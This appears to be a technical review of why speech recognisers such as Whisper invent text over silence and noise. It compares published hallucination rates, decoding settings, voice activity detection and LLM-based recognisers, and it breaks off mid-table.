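Whisper's training data included a sample of the segments without speech, which Radford and colleagues trained the decoder to mark with a no-speech token. The decoder normally predicts a language token first, then a task token (transcription or translation), the text and an end token. When a segment has no speech, the no-speech token replaces the language token.

Whisper has a no-speech token, but it doesn't normally output it. OpenAI's program supplies the language and task tokens itself, then lets the decoder write text whether or not anyone is speaking. The program reads the probability of the no-speech token separately and, as *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) explains, uses it to decide whether to reject the segment. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) says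 that silence "is not a token it can emit", which is literally wrong but fairly describes how Whisper normally runs.

No text token stands for silence, so the decoder can only leave a transcript empty by producing the end token first. Its training probably included few examples of this, because silent segments had the no-speech token in place of the language token, and words nearly always followed a language token. After a language token, an empty transcript would therefore have a very low prior.

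The rejection step isn't always available either. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a program many companies use to run models, has no setting for a no-speech threshold.

### What Whisper writes over noise

Barański and colleagues ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings without speech. Most came from AudioSet, a collection of short YouTube clips. The researchers had removed the clips whose labels suggested voices, singing or music, and added smaller sound collections, artificial noise and pure silence. Whisper wrote text for 40.3% of the recordings.

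"Thank you" made up nearly a quarter of these texts, followed by "thanks for watching" at 10.32% and "so" at 3.80%. A credit to the Amara.org subtitling community made up 0.46%. Whisper produced 41,231 different texts, and all but 1,270 of them appeared only once.

The ranking looks much more like the language of online video than like English in general. Barański and colleagues scored each phrase with a language model built from Wikipedia, which gave "the" a far higher probability than "thank you", and "thank you" a far higher probability than "thanks for watching". Yet Whisper wrote "the" only 2.50% of the time. Wikipedia is an odd measure of spoken English, but people rarely say "thanks for watching" in conversation either.

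Clip length mattered a great deal. Barański and colleagues cut 200 recordings, or joined copies of them together, to make clips of set lengths.

| Clip length | Clips with text | Texts among the 30 commonest phrases | Texts identical to the original recording's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 52.1% | 84.2% | 25.3% |
| 10 seconds | 11.6% | 47.1% | 30.8% |
| 20 seconds | 27.4% | 47.5% | 28.1% |
| 30 seconds | 62.3% | 84.6% | 17.8% |

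The same sound could produce text at one length and nothing at another, and the text usually changed with the length. Padding may explain part of the pattern. Whisper pads shorter inputs to 30 seconds, so a one-second clip becomes a brief noise followed by 29 seconds of silence. That might explain the stock phrases in short clips, but it can't explain why the rate rises again between 10 and 30 seconds.

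The type of sound made less difference, with rates between 31.4% and 48.9% across six broad categories. It did sometimes influence the words in the output, although nobody had spoken. Animal noises led to texts such as "woof", and Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala report that a car horn was transcribed as "the train is coming up".

Noise around speech caused similar errors. Barański and colleagues took 80 short recordings that Whisper transcribed correctly and added sounds before the speech, after it, or both. Loops or known stock phrases appeared in 0.3% of the transcripts when the added sounds lasted one second, 11.9% when they lasted 10 seconds, and 44.5% when they lasted 30 seconds.

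In a further test, they replaced the added sounds with pure silence. The overall hallucination rate fell from 21.1% to 17.1%, but stock phrases appeared in 67.5% of the hallucinations over silence, compared with 21.6% over other sounds. We would expect this if the model falls back on its prior when the audio provides no evidence.

### Why published rates for one model differ so much

Zolkepli tested large-v3 on 42 clips of room tone, the faint background noise of an empty room. The model wrote words for 61.9% of the clips and produced at least a full stop for all of them. With so few clips, each one changes the result by 2.4 percentage points. Barański and colleagues discarded outputs that contained only punctuation, so they would have counted some of these clips as producing no text.

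Rejection thresholds also change the count. OpenAI's default rule discards text if the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and the average log probability of its tokens is below −1. Radford and colleagues added the second condition because the no-speech probability alone was unreliable. But Aparin and colleagues note that Whisper often assigns high probability to text it invents, in which case the second condition isn't met and the text is kept.

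The table shows results for large-v3. UrbanSound8K contains 8,732 clips of city noise, each up to four seconds long. ESC-50 and FSD50K are collections of everyday sounds.

| Source | Recordings | What counts as a hallucination | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | UrbanSound8K | any output at all | 99.97% |
| Aparin and colleagues | 26,963 mixed recordings, including UrbanSound8K | output kept unless it meets both conditions | 86.88% |
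| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | UrbanSound8K | output kept unless no-speech probability exceeds 0.6 | 76.08% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | ESC-50 | the same | 44.25% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | FSD50K, filtered | the same | 21.35% |
| Zolkepli | FSD50K, 1,168 checked clips | any output containing words | 89.9% |
| Barański and colleagues | 301,317 mixed recordings | letters or digits, default settings | 40.3% |

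The first row comes from *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025). Its 99.97% and Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's 76.08% come from the same model and recordings, so the rejection rule probably explains much of the gap. Other differences in set-up may contribute, since the two papers also report different word error rates for large-v3 on clean audiobook speech, 2.12% in *Calm-Whisper* and 4.06% in Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala.

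Wang and colleagues also ran a CTC recogniser, which can output blanks. It wrote text for 13.52% of the UrbanSound8K clips. The gap fits the idea that an autoregressive decoder makes the problem worse, but the two models also had different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the decoder's effect.

The choice of recordings can matter even more than the rule. Zolkepli searched several public speech and sound collections for failures, running Whisper large-v3 on 8,000 clips from each. A clip counted if Whisper repeated a token at least six times in a row, or wrote words where a voice activity detector found no speech. On AudioSet, 54.70% of clips counted, compared with 0.41% on GigaSpeech, although both contain YouTube audio. GigaSpeech includes only the stretches of its recordings where people speak, which leaves Whisper few chances to write over silence. The failure rate therefore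 depends as much on the collection as on Whisper, and testing only on collections trimmed to speech would make the fault look very rare.

### Invented sentences in interviews

Recordings of real conversations contain both speech and pauses. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) used interviews from AphasiaBank, a research archive that covers people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and a control group without the disorder. Interviewees talked about their lives, retold fairy tales or described pictures. The researchers cut the interviews into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and sent them to OpenAI's hosted version of Whisper in April and May 2023.

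Invented text often changed from one run to the next, so they could look for hallucinations without checking every segment by hand. They manually reviewed only the segments whose two transcripts differed by several tokens and were longer than what the person had said. After this review, 187 segments remained, or 1.4%.

The method misses any invented text that was the same in both runs. Stock phrases seem especially likely to repeat, so the true rate was probably higher, as Koenecke and colleagues acknowledge.

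They judged 38% of the hallucinated transcripts harmful. Some added violence. For example, a sentence about a boy taking an umbrella continued with a passage about killing people. Others invented names, family relationships or illnesses, and some thanked viewers or sent readers to a website. In most of the examples, Whisper transcribed the real words well and then added invented text, so a reader would have little reason to suspect the ending.

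Whisper hallucinated on 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. The difference remained (1.8% against 1.1%) when the researchers matched the groups on age, sex, education and other traits. Pauses are a likely explanation, since on average 41% of the audio from people with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% in the control group.

Pauses are linked to hallucinations, but only modestly. In a statistical model that included speakers' traits and the number of words, an increase from 15% to 41% non-vocal audio went with about 28% higher odds of a hallucination. Within the aphasia group, segments with hallucinations were 42.4% non-vocal, compared with 40.6% for the rest. Segments with more words also had more hallucinations, which pauses don't explain.

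In December 2023 Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 segments again, and only 12 still produced hallucinations. Chance could account for some of the drop, because they had selected segments that failed in the spring. But those segments had produced 312 hallucinated transcripts in 374 runs, so a fall to 12 in 187 suggests a real improvement. The researchers credit an update to Whisper in late November. In a random sample of 250 segments from the full set, they found one new hallucination.

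The researchers also sent the 187 segments to services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, found no comparable hallucinations, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But the test favoured the competitors, because the researchers had chosen segments on which Whisper had failed, and another service might fail on different ones. A service that hallucinated at random on 1.4% of segments would still have about a 7% chance of producing no hallucinations in 187. Zero hallucinations across several services is better evidence that they hallucinated less than Whisper, but it doesn't prove that they never hallucinated.

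### Other recognisers hallucinate too

A later dataset shows that the fault extends beyond OpenAI's models. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) ran seven recognisers on Earnings-22, a collection of company earnings calls with speakers from 27 countries. Four were versions of OpenAI's Whisper, and the other three were Nvidia's, two Canary models and one Parakeet model.

Paid annotators listened to 3,611 clips and marked words with no phonetic match in the audio as hallucinations. Two people checked each clip, and a third settled disagreements. They found hallucinations in 23.8% of outputs from Whisper large-v3, 43.8% from the older large-v2, and between 30.4% and 33.7% from the three Nvidia models.

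The researchers deliberately picked clips on which the recognisers disagreed most, because disagreement often signals an error, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. The dataset still gives a rough lower bound. The annotators marked errors in 858 of large-v3's outputs, and Earnings-22 has 57,390 segments. Even if every other segment were free of hallucinations, the rate would be about 1.5%, close to what Koenecke and colleagues found in very different recordings.

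The annotators excluded clips without speech, so HALAS also shows that a recogniser can invent words while someone is talking. Ten phrases made up 59% of large-v3's hallucinations and 83% of Parakeet's. Thirteen words and phrases, including "thank you", "okay" and "you", appeared on the lists of hallucinations for all seven models. Many hallucinations were minor fillers, but a language model used to assess severity rated more than a quarter of large-v3's as serious distortions of meaning. Researchers have since used HALAS to test automatic detectors.

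### Hospital use and OpenAI's newer models

In October 2024, the Associated Press investigation *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a tool based on Whisper to transcribe medical visits. Its maker, Nabla, estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million visits. Schellmann also worked on the AphasiaBank study.

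Nabla said that it knew about the hallucinations and was working to reduce them, and that clinicians had to edit and approve each note. But the tool erased the original audio, for what the company called data safety reasons, so a clinician who doubted a sentence in the notes could not go back and listen. OpenAI had advised against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts". Burke and Schellmann also describe a made-up drug, "hyperactivated antibiotics", though they don't say that it came from a patient's record.

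Some figures in the article are much higher than the rate of about 1%, but they count whole recordings rather than short segments. In informal reports, one researcher found hallucinations in 8 of every 10 transcripts of public meetings that he inspected, and a developer found them in nearly all of his 26,000 transcripts. A 20-minute recording contains 120 ten-second segments. If each had an independent 1.4% chance of a hallucination, the transcript would have an 82% chance of containing at least one.

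OpenAI has since moved to newer models. It reported that the December 2025 version of its small transcription model produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than the second version of Whisper in an internal test with background noise and silence. It didn't give an absolute rate, so it isn't clear how often the newer model still hallucinated.

OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) recommends testing how a system handles empty audio. The newer models also accept a list of keywords that may come up in a recording, a form of contextual biasing, and the guide tells developers to check that the transcript doesn't include listed words nobody said.

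OpenAI will shut down its hosted version of Whisper on February 26, 2027. Whisper will remain in use, because anyone can download the model and run it. Zolkepli puts downloads of large-v3 at about 4.6 million a month.

### How other models can inherit the fault

Developers also use Whisper's transcripts to train other models. In distillation, they run a large model over unlabelled recordings and train another model on the resulting transcripts. Distil-Whisper and the Japanese Kotoba-Whisper learned from Whisper this way. Nvidia used a similar process to build Granary, a speech collection in 25 European languages, and trained later versions of Canary and Parakeet on it.

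The developers know that Whisper invents text, so they filter its transcripts. If Whisper writes "thank you for watching" over closing music, the filter detects the phrase and discards the clip. This keeps the student from learning to write that phrase over music, but leaves it without an example showing that the correct output is nothing. Zolkepli argues that the student copies the teacher's behaviour on clean speech and, with no examples to correct it, keeps the teacher's prior everywhere else. Collections already cut to speech widen this gap in the training data because they contain few silent clips.

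The mechanism is plausible, but Zolkepli didn't test it on a distilled student. The comparison covered three models from OpenAI and two that a Malaysian group had trained further. Wang and colleagues mention contrary evidence from Distil-Whisper's makers, who reported that it produced fewer hallucinations than the original Whisper on long recordings. This doesn't refute the argument, because long recordings consist mostly of speech and the predicted failure concerns clips without any. A direct test would run teacher and student on the same speechless clips and apply the same rejection rule to both.

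The phrase lists in HALAS don't show whether a student model learned its phrases from Whisper. The three OpenAI versions of Whisper had very similar lists, while Parakeet's differed from most of the others. A student could also learn "thank you" and "okay" from ordinary speech rather than from Whisper.

Developers who filter their training data can still include audio without speech. Zolkepli notes that the makers of Canary-1B-v2, one of the models trained on Granary, added non-speech audio to its training to reduce hallucinations. When a filter flags a clip that has a transcript but really contains no speech, a developer could also keep the clip and replace the text with an empty transcript.

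## How do decoding settings change what a recogniser invents?

The same Whisper model can produce different transcripts of the same recording. The model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and a separate procedure called decoding turns those probabilities into a transcript. Developers can change the decoding settings without retraining the model, and some settings make invented text much more common.

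### Greedy decoding, beam search and sampling

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step and never goes back, so it can miss a transcript that starts with a less probable token but is more probable overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over a stretch of noise a recogniser gives "the" a probability of 0.30 as the first word and "thank" 0.25. Greedy decoding picks "the". No token after "the" has a probability above 0.2, so the full transcript has a probability of at most 0.30 × 0.2, or 0.06. After "thank", "you" has a probability of 0.95 and the end token then has 0.9, so "Thank you" has a probability of 0.25 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.21.

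Beam search keeps several partial transcripts at once. With a beam size of 2, the program extends both "the" and "thank", scores the results, keeps the best two and repeats. In this example it finds "thank you". A beam size of 1 is the same as greedy decoding.

Sampling picks each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the choice is:

p_T(token) ∝ p(token)^(1/T)

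A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. As the temperature approaches 0, nearly all the probability moves to the most likely token, so programs don't sample when the temperature is set to 0.

Sampling can break a repetition loop. If the repeated token has a probability of 0.9 at every step and one other token has 0.1, greedy decoding never leaves the loop. At a temperature of 1, sampling has a 10% chance of leaving at each step and an 88% chance of leaving within 20 steps. At a temperature of 0.2, the chance per step is about 1 in 59,000. Escaping a loop therefore takes a fairly high temperature, which also makes wrong words more likely everywhere else.

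### Whisper's retries and thresholds

Radford and colleagues built a procedure around Whisper for recordings longer than its 30-second window. For each window, the program does the following:

1. It gives the decoder the text of the previous window as context, provided that text came from a temperature below 0.5.
2. It decodes at temperature 0 with a beam size of 5. The first timestamp has to fall within the first second, because the decoder sometimes skips the opening words.
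3. It checks the result. If the average log probability of the tokens is below −1, or the compression ratio is above 2.4, it tries again at a temperature of 0.2, then 0.4, and so on up to 1.0.
4. It applies the no-speech rule described earlier, which discards the text as silence only if the average log probability is also below −1.
5. It moves the window forward according to the timestamps the decoder wrote.

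An average log probability of −1 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.37. The compression ratio is the text's size divided by its compressed size, so repetition raises it. "Thank you" written 20 times in a row takes up about 200 bytes and compresses to about 20, so its ratio is roughly 10 and it fails the check. "Thank you" written once has no repetition to compress. If the decoder also gave it a high probability, it passes both checks and the program doesn't retry.

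The evidence on retries is mixed. Radford and colleagues added the steps one at a time and measured the word error rate on seven collections of long recordings. Adding retries changed none of the seven figures, and the paper doesn't explain why. In *Experiments with Whisper ASR Model Parameters*, the GDELT Project switched retries off for a news broadcast. The output became the same on every run, but repeated text replaced more than half of the broadcast.

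Retries also helped in *CAST* (Mishra, Bolla and colleagues, 2026), which describes a captioning system at Warner Bros. Discovery. The system flagged 55 of 9,001 segments for repetition. After it decoded them again with Whisper's series of temperatures, 37 no longer triggered the repetition check, though the new text wasn't necessarily correct. In an answer that GDELT quotes, Whisper's creators likewise warned that text from a high temperature is less likely to loop but also less likely to be right.

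The rules can also interfere with one another. The no-speech probability doesn't depend on the temperature, so OpenAI's code change *Avoid computing higher temperatures on no_speech segments* skipped the retries for any window where that probability was high. If a loop in such a window had a high average log probability, the program neither retried it nor discarded it as silence. OpenAI's later *Bugfix* skipped the retries only if the log probability was also low.

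### Wider beams find more stock phrases

Barański and colleagues tested different beam sizes on their recordings of speech with added sounds. They fixed the temperature at 0, which rules out retries. The table gives the share of recordings whose transcripts contained a loop or a phrase from their list of common hallucinations. Some transcripts contained both. The last two columns are derived from the paper's breakdown.

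| Beam size | Either | Loop | Listed phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5% | 15.2% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 28.0% | 17.1% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 28.2% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

Loops were as common with a beam size of 5 as with 1, so the whole rise came from listed phrases. The "thank you" example suggests that this is because a stock phrase is very predictable once it has begun, so a search that keeps a less probable first word is more likely to find it. When the added sounds also overlapped the speech, the overall rate rose further, from 20.3% to 37.4%, and loops also became more common.

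Radford and colleagues chose beam search because greedy decoding more often got stuck repeating text in loops. On their long recordings, which are mostly speech, beam search lowered the average word error rate from 11.0% to 10.6%, although it raised the rate on TED talks and on clips from a comedy show. A wide beam seems to help when the audio contains plenty of speech and hurt when it contains long stretches of other sound.

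In Barański and colleagues' final comparison of remedies, however, a beam size of 1 brought no gain. They detected hallucinations in 21.3% of recordings both with that setting and without any remedy, probably because their default was already greedy decoding, which is nearly the same procedure. A copy of OpenAI's code on Hugging Face, *sovits5.0 / whisper /decoding.py*, sets no beam size unless the user supplies one. Reducing the beam size can only help where someone has raised it, as in Cloudflare's hosted *whisper large v3 turbo*, which has a documented default of 5.

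### The most probable text can be the wrong one

Beam search checks only a small fraction of the possible texts. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) asked what a complete search would find in machine translation. They built translations token by token and abandoned each one once its probability fell below that of the most probable finished translation found so far. This never discards the most probable translation, because adding tokens cannot raise the probability.

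For more than half of the sentences in an English–German test set, a translation model assigned the highest probability to an empty translation. Beam search usually missed the most probable output, even with a beam size of 100. These misses are part of the reason it produced useful translations at ordinary beam sizes.

Chorowski and Jaitly's recogniser favoured the empty transcript because each extra token lowers a transcript's total probability. The same happens in translation. If a correct translation has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.7 each, its total probability is about 0.0008, so an empty translation with a probability of 0.001 ranks above it.

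Whisper makes the opposite error when the audio contains only noise. The correct output is empty text, but a wider search finds "thank you". In both cases the search works correctly, but the model's probabilities are wrong. A better search can therefore make the output worse, because the most probable text may not be faithful to the input.

### Limits on length and repetition

A program can also restrict what the decoder may write. Muller and Roberts (2026), in *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR*, tested a small version of Whisper on Mandarin speakers with dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speech. Their first result was a character error rate of 103.57%. This measure counts characters instead of words because written Mandarin has no spaces. The decoder was greedy and could write up to 200 tokens for clips that lasted 2.4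 seconds on average, enough to repeat itself many times.

Muller and Roberts then raised the beam size to 5, stopped any sequence of three tokens from appearing twice, and tied the maximum transcript length to the duration of the clip. The error rate fell by 26 points to 77.57%, with no change to the model. They changed all three settings together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. Most of the improvement probably came from suppressing loops, because versions of the model with further training on dysarthric speech looped less and improved by only 1.9 to 4.6 points.

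The old settings had also roughly doubled the apparent benefit of that further training. The best version beat the original model by 24 points with the corrected settings, but the gap would have been more than 45 points with the old ones. Anyone who compares a new model with an unmodified Whisper without first checking the decoding settings may credit the new model with fixing a problem that a length limit could have fixed.

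These restrictions can also cause errors. A ban on repeated sequences applies even when the speaker really repeats a phrase. A short fixed limit would suit most of the clips but cut off the longest, which last 18 seconds.

### Removing non-speech before the recogniser runs

A voice activity detector works on the input instead. It marks the stretches that contain speech, and the program passes only those to the recogniser. Barański and colleagues compared two detectors with other remedies, using speech with a new set of added sounds.

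| Remedy | Detected hallucinations | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 104.8% |
| Skip silences longer than 20 seconds | 14.6% | 39.8% |
| WebRTC detector | 12.5% | 68.3% |
| Silero detector | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Delete loops and listed phrases from the transcript | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Silero detector, then delete | 0.0% | 6.5% |

The zeros for deletion are automatic, because the deletion rules also define what counts as a hallucination. The word error rates are more informative. Silero removed most of the errors caused by the added sounds, and the choice of detector matters a lot. Whisper had transcribed all the speech correctly before the researchers added the sounds, so the remaining 8% comes from the sounds or from the detector's mistakes.

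Voice activity detectors find speech fairly easily in clear recordings with added non-speech sounds. Television is harder because music and effects often cover the dialogue. Mishra and colleagues found that a single detection pass can miss faint speech and still let near-silent segments through. Their system rechecks rejected stretches with progressively looser settings. Audio that every pass rejects reaches the recogniser only if a large multimodal model identifies an intelligible word in it and a second detector finds speech.

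Compared with a standard one-pass system, the system with the new detection method reduced missing words from 28.8 to 19.1 per thousand and inserted words from 19.1 to 17.4. It also separated voices from music and used another model for song lyrics, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the detection method. The results still show the risk of relying on a detector, because the recogniser can't transcribe speech that the detector leaves out.

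### How errors spread from one window to the next

During training, Whisper sometimes received the preceding transcript as context, which can help it resolve unclear words. But an error in one window then becomes part of the prior for the next. If a window ends in "thank you thank you", another "thank you" becomes more probable, and the new audio has to provide more evidence against it. If the phrase appears again, the program passes it on again. Step 1 of Whisper's procedure stops text produced by high-temperature retries from being passed to the next window, but it doesn't stop an invented phrase that the decoder wrote with high probability at temperature 0.

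In Radford and colleagues' tests, giving Whisper its transcript of the preceding audio improved accuracy on five of the seven collections and lowered the average error rate from 10.2% to 10.0%, but it raised the rate on the comedy clips from 4.6% to 6.2%. Barański and colleagues suspect that the extra rules Whisper applies to recordings over 30 seconds help explain why longer added sounds caused more hallucinations.

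Bain, Huh and colleagues (2023) point out in *WhisperX* that a wrong timestamp can also spread errors, because it misplaces the next window and these shifts can add up. Their system cuts the recording where a voice activity detector finds little speech, merges the pieces into chunks of up to 30 seconds, and transcribes each chunk without earlier text. On a set of YouTube videos, inserted words fell from 3.2% with Whisper to 2.2% with WhisperX, and repeated five-word sequences fell from 131 to 75. Whisper also ran without earlier text, so the gain came from how WhisperX cut the audio. Bain and colleagues say that leaving out earlier text also reduces hallucinations, but give no figures for that change alone.

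Cutting audio carelessly greatly increases transcription errors. When Bain and colleagues split TED talks into windows without a voice activity detector and transcribed them in parallel, the word error rate was 78.8%. When they cut at quiet points, it was 9.7%.

Newer LLM-based recognisers can transcribe up to an hour of audio in one pass. This avoids joins between chunks, but a single loop can ruin the whole transcript. In *MURMUR*, Lee, Kamahori and Kasikci (2026) ran one such model, VibeVoice-ASR, three times on each of 80 recorded meetings. In 27 of the 240 runs, the model fell into a loop and never finished. No recording under 30 minutes failed, and the same recording could fail in one run and succeed in another.

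Lee and colleagues then cut the meetings into chunks of about five and a half minutes. On one Mandarin collection, 13 of 177 chunks still looped, but each loop spoiled one chunk instead of an entire meeting. On an English collection, the word error rate fell from 30.4% to 23.8%. Part of that drop came from the scoring, which counted any unfinished transcript from this model as 100% wrong.

Shorter chunks would confine loops further but give the model less context. With 30-second chunks, the model was much worse at working out who was speaking. Lee and colleagues also tried penalising repeated tokens, but found no setting that reliably stopped the loops without making other transcripts worse.

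### What other serving programs leave out

Whisper's retries and thresholds are part of OpenAI's program and aren't included with the model's weights. Zolkepli notes that vLLM has no settings for the no-speech threshold, the compression ratio, the average log probability or the use of earlier text. Without the thresholds, vLLM doesn't retry when the decoder loops or discard low-probability text that the decoder writes over silence. A developer who tests Whisper with OpenAI's program and then moves it to vLLM may therefore see failures that the tests didn't reveal.

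Other services keep more of the procedure. Cloudflare's version lets users set all three thresholds and stop the model from using earlier text as context, which its documentation recommends as a possible way to prevent loops. It also includes a voice activity detector, which is off by default.

Developers can rebuild some of the checks if the service returns the values they need. OpenAI's *Create transcription* shows that its hosted Whisper can report the temperature, average log probability and compression ratio of each segment. OpenAI says two of Whisper's successors, gpt-4o-transcribe and gpt-4o-mini-transcribe, don't support the detailed format that includes these values. Developers can calculate the compression ratio for any recogniser because it needs only the finished text, and they can run a voice activity detector before sending the audio.

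## Does a stronger language model make a recogniser invent more?

The evidence doesn't support the ranking we would expect if a strong prior were enough to cause invention, with LLM-based recognisers inventing the most, then Whisper, then recognisers with no language model. The decoder in an LLM-based recogniser has learned from far more text than any collection of transcripts contains, but how much detail about the audio reaches the decoder seems to matter at least as much as the decoder's size.

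### Nine recognisers on damaged recordings

Ginjala and colleagues tested whether large language models make speech recognition less fair to some groups of speakers by running nine recognisers on about 43,000 English recordings. One was wav2vec2, a CTC model with no language model. Three were versions of Whisper, and five were LLM-based: Canary-Qwen and two sizes each of Qwen3-ASR and Granite-Speech. The recordings came from Common Voice and from Fair-Speech, a Meta collection in which people from different backgrounds read the same prompts.

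The researchers then damaged the recordings by adding noise, adding echo, inserting silence, or masking the audio (replacing short chunks with zeros), each at three strengths. A strong prior helped against noise. When the noise was as loud as the speech, the error rate of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B on Fair-Speech rose only from 4.7% to 7.4%.

Masking did the most damage, because it removes parts of the speech entirely. The table shows results on Fair-Speech with 30% of the audio masked.

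| Recogniser | Audio compression before the LLM | Inserted words | Share in loops | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small | no LLM | 51,797 | 86% | 57.8% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | no LLM | 10,365 | 35% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | low | 1,353 | 3% | 33.9% |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | medium | 4,552 | 30% | 35.8% |
| Granite-Speech-2B | high | 7,689 | 49–57% (both sizes) | 43.4% |
| Granite-Speech-8B | high | 10,187 | 49–57% (both sizes) | 38.4% |

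Whisper-small inserted 38 times as many words as Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. Without the loops, the ratio is about 5.5. Whisper could write up to 440 tokens per recording, so about 100 of the 26,470 recordings would have been enough to produce all of Whisper-small's looped words. The LLM-based recognisers' lower limit of 256 tokens can't explain the gap, because Whisper-small would still have produced more than 20,000 looped words with that limit.

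Fewer than 2% of wav2vec2's insertions were loops, which makes sense because a CTC model predicts each label without using the earlier ones. But on undamaged Fair-Speech recordings of White speakers, its insertion rate was 7.30%, while the other eight models ranged from 0.64% to 3.92%. Many of these insertions were garbled spellings of real sounds, so a count of inserted words includes errors that aren't inventions.

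### Whisper and Indian-accented speech

Larger Whisper models usually inserted fewer words. On US accents, the insertion rate fell from 1.93% for the small model to 1.30% for the medium one and 0.96% for large-v3. On Indian accents it fell from 3.22% to 1.53%, then jumped to 9.62% for large-v3. None of the LLM-based recognisers exceeded 3.07%.

A few recordings may account for much of this jump. Large-v3 inserted 495 words across 511 recordings, and 213 of them were in loops, few enough that they could all come from one transcript. Ginjala and colleagues class another 236 as function words, such as "the" and "of". Some of these may also come from loops, since one loop they quote repeats "the 1st day of". That leaves 46 other words, compared with 49 for the medium model and 101 for the small one. The 95% confidence interval for large-v3's word error rate on this group is wide, from 9.5% to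 43.5%, as one would expect if a few transcripts went badly wrong.

The researchers also inserted silence equal to 75% of each recording's length. Large-v3's insertion rate then fell from 9.6% to 2.6% on Indian accents but rose from 0.8% to 22.1% on accents from England. An Indian accent may make loops more likely, but it can't be the whole cause, because adding silence shifted the problem to another group.

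All nine recognisers made the most errors on Black speakers. The highest error rate for any ethnic group was 2.28 to 3.68 times the lowest in the LLM-based recognisers and 3.13 to 4.04 times in Whisper, so the large language models didn't widen the gap.

### Why compression could matter more than decoder size

Granite-Speech-2B and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B are similar in size, yet Granite inserted nearly six times as many words under masking. Ginjala and colleagues attribute such differences to how strongly each system compresses the audio. An encoder produces many vectors per second, and processing all of them in a large language model takes a lot of computation. Granite therefore uses a Q-former, a small network that summarises the encoder's output in fewer vectors, while Qwen3-ASR passes on more of the detail.

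By Bayes' rule, compressing the audio could strengthen the prior's influence without changing the prior. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior favours a common phrase by 5 to 1, while the full audio favours the rare phrase that the speaker said by 20 to 1. The rare phrase is then more probable by 4 to 1. If compression blurs the sounds so that the audio favours the rare phrase by only 3 to 1, the common phrase becomes more probable by 5 to 3. With the full audio, a larger decoder would make the same error only if its prior favoured the common phrase by more than 20 to 1.

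Compression might also explain the loops. A decoder has to keep track of which parts of the recording it has already transcribed. If neighbouring stretches of audio look alike after compression, the decoder may lose track of its position and rely on the words it has just written.

However, the comparison can't isolate the effect of compression, because the three LLM-based designs also differ in their encoders, language models and training data. The researchers label compression as low, medium or high without measuring it. Whisper has no Q-former but still falls into loops, so strong compression can't be the only cause. A clean test would be to train the same encoder and language model several times, changing only the amount of compression.

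Comparisons within a model family are cleaner, but their results conflict. The two Granite models share an encoder. On Indian accents, the larger one inserted 158 words, 111 of them in loops, while the smaller one inserted 42, none in loops. With Qwen3-ASR, the larger model inserted fewer words than the smaller one, 35 compared with 54.

### Enlarging only the language model

*Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to a controlled test. The researchers connected Whisper's encoder to a model from SmolLM2, a family of small language models, and trained the system on 100 hours of audiobooks. They then replaced the language model with larger versions.

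| Language model | Word error rate | Reported hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million parameters | 6.58% | 8.69% |
| 360 million parameters | 5.79% | 10.64% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 4.69% | 12.76% |

At face value, this is strong support for the simple expectation. The larger language models made fewer errors overall but hallucinated more.

The hallucination rates don't match their definition, though. Yan and colleagues define hallucinated words as a type of insertion and divide them by the length of the reference, so the rate should be no higher than the insertion rate. Yet the smallest model had an insertion rate of 0.74% and a hallucination rate of 8.69%. If the figures are instead shares of the inserted words, the number of hallucinated words could have fallen while their share rose. The paper doesn't give insertion rates for the two larger models, so we can't check whether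 it did.

The insertion rates are firmer evidence about the effect of access to the audio. A plain version of the smallest system had an insertion rate of 3.69%. With the same language model, adding timing information from a CTC module and extra attention layers that attend to the audio throughout the decoder cut the rate to 0.74%. Removing the extra attention layers raised it back to 3.50%. Better access to the audio greatly reduced insertions without changing the language model's size, which fits the compression explanation.

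The researchers also looked for the cause inside the plain version by switching off parts of the language model and measuring how much the probability of each hallucinated word changed. Switching off self-attention, which lets the model draw on the audio and earlier text, had a larger effect than switching off the layers that process each position separately. Attention to the audio increased in the deeper layers for correct words, but for hallucinated words nearly all the attention went to text in every layer.

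One would expect this pattern if the prior had overridden the audio, but it doesn't show that self-attention specifically is the cause. In the plain version, all information about the audio and earlier words passes through self-attention, so switching it off should disturb almost any word. The researchers measured the effect only on hallucinated words.

### Unfamiliar kinds of speech

*Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 recognisers on speech from settings such as courtrooms, medical consultations and air traffic control. GPT-4o mini, a language model from OpenAI, compared each transcript with the reference and decided whether it contained a hallucination. The table gives the percentage of recordings whose transcripts did. The last column averages all 13 test sets.

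| Recogniser | Audiobooks | Medical | US Supreme Court | Air traffic control | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
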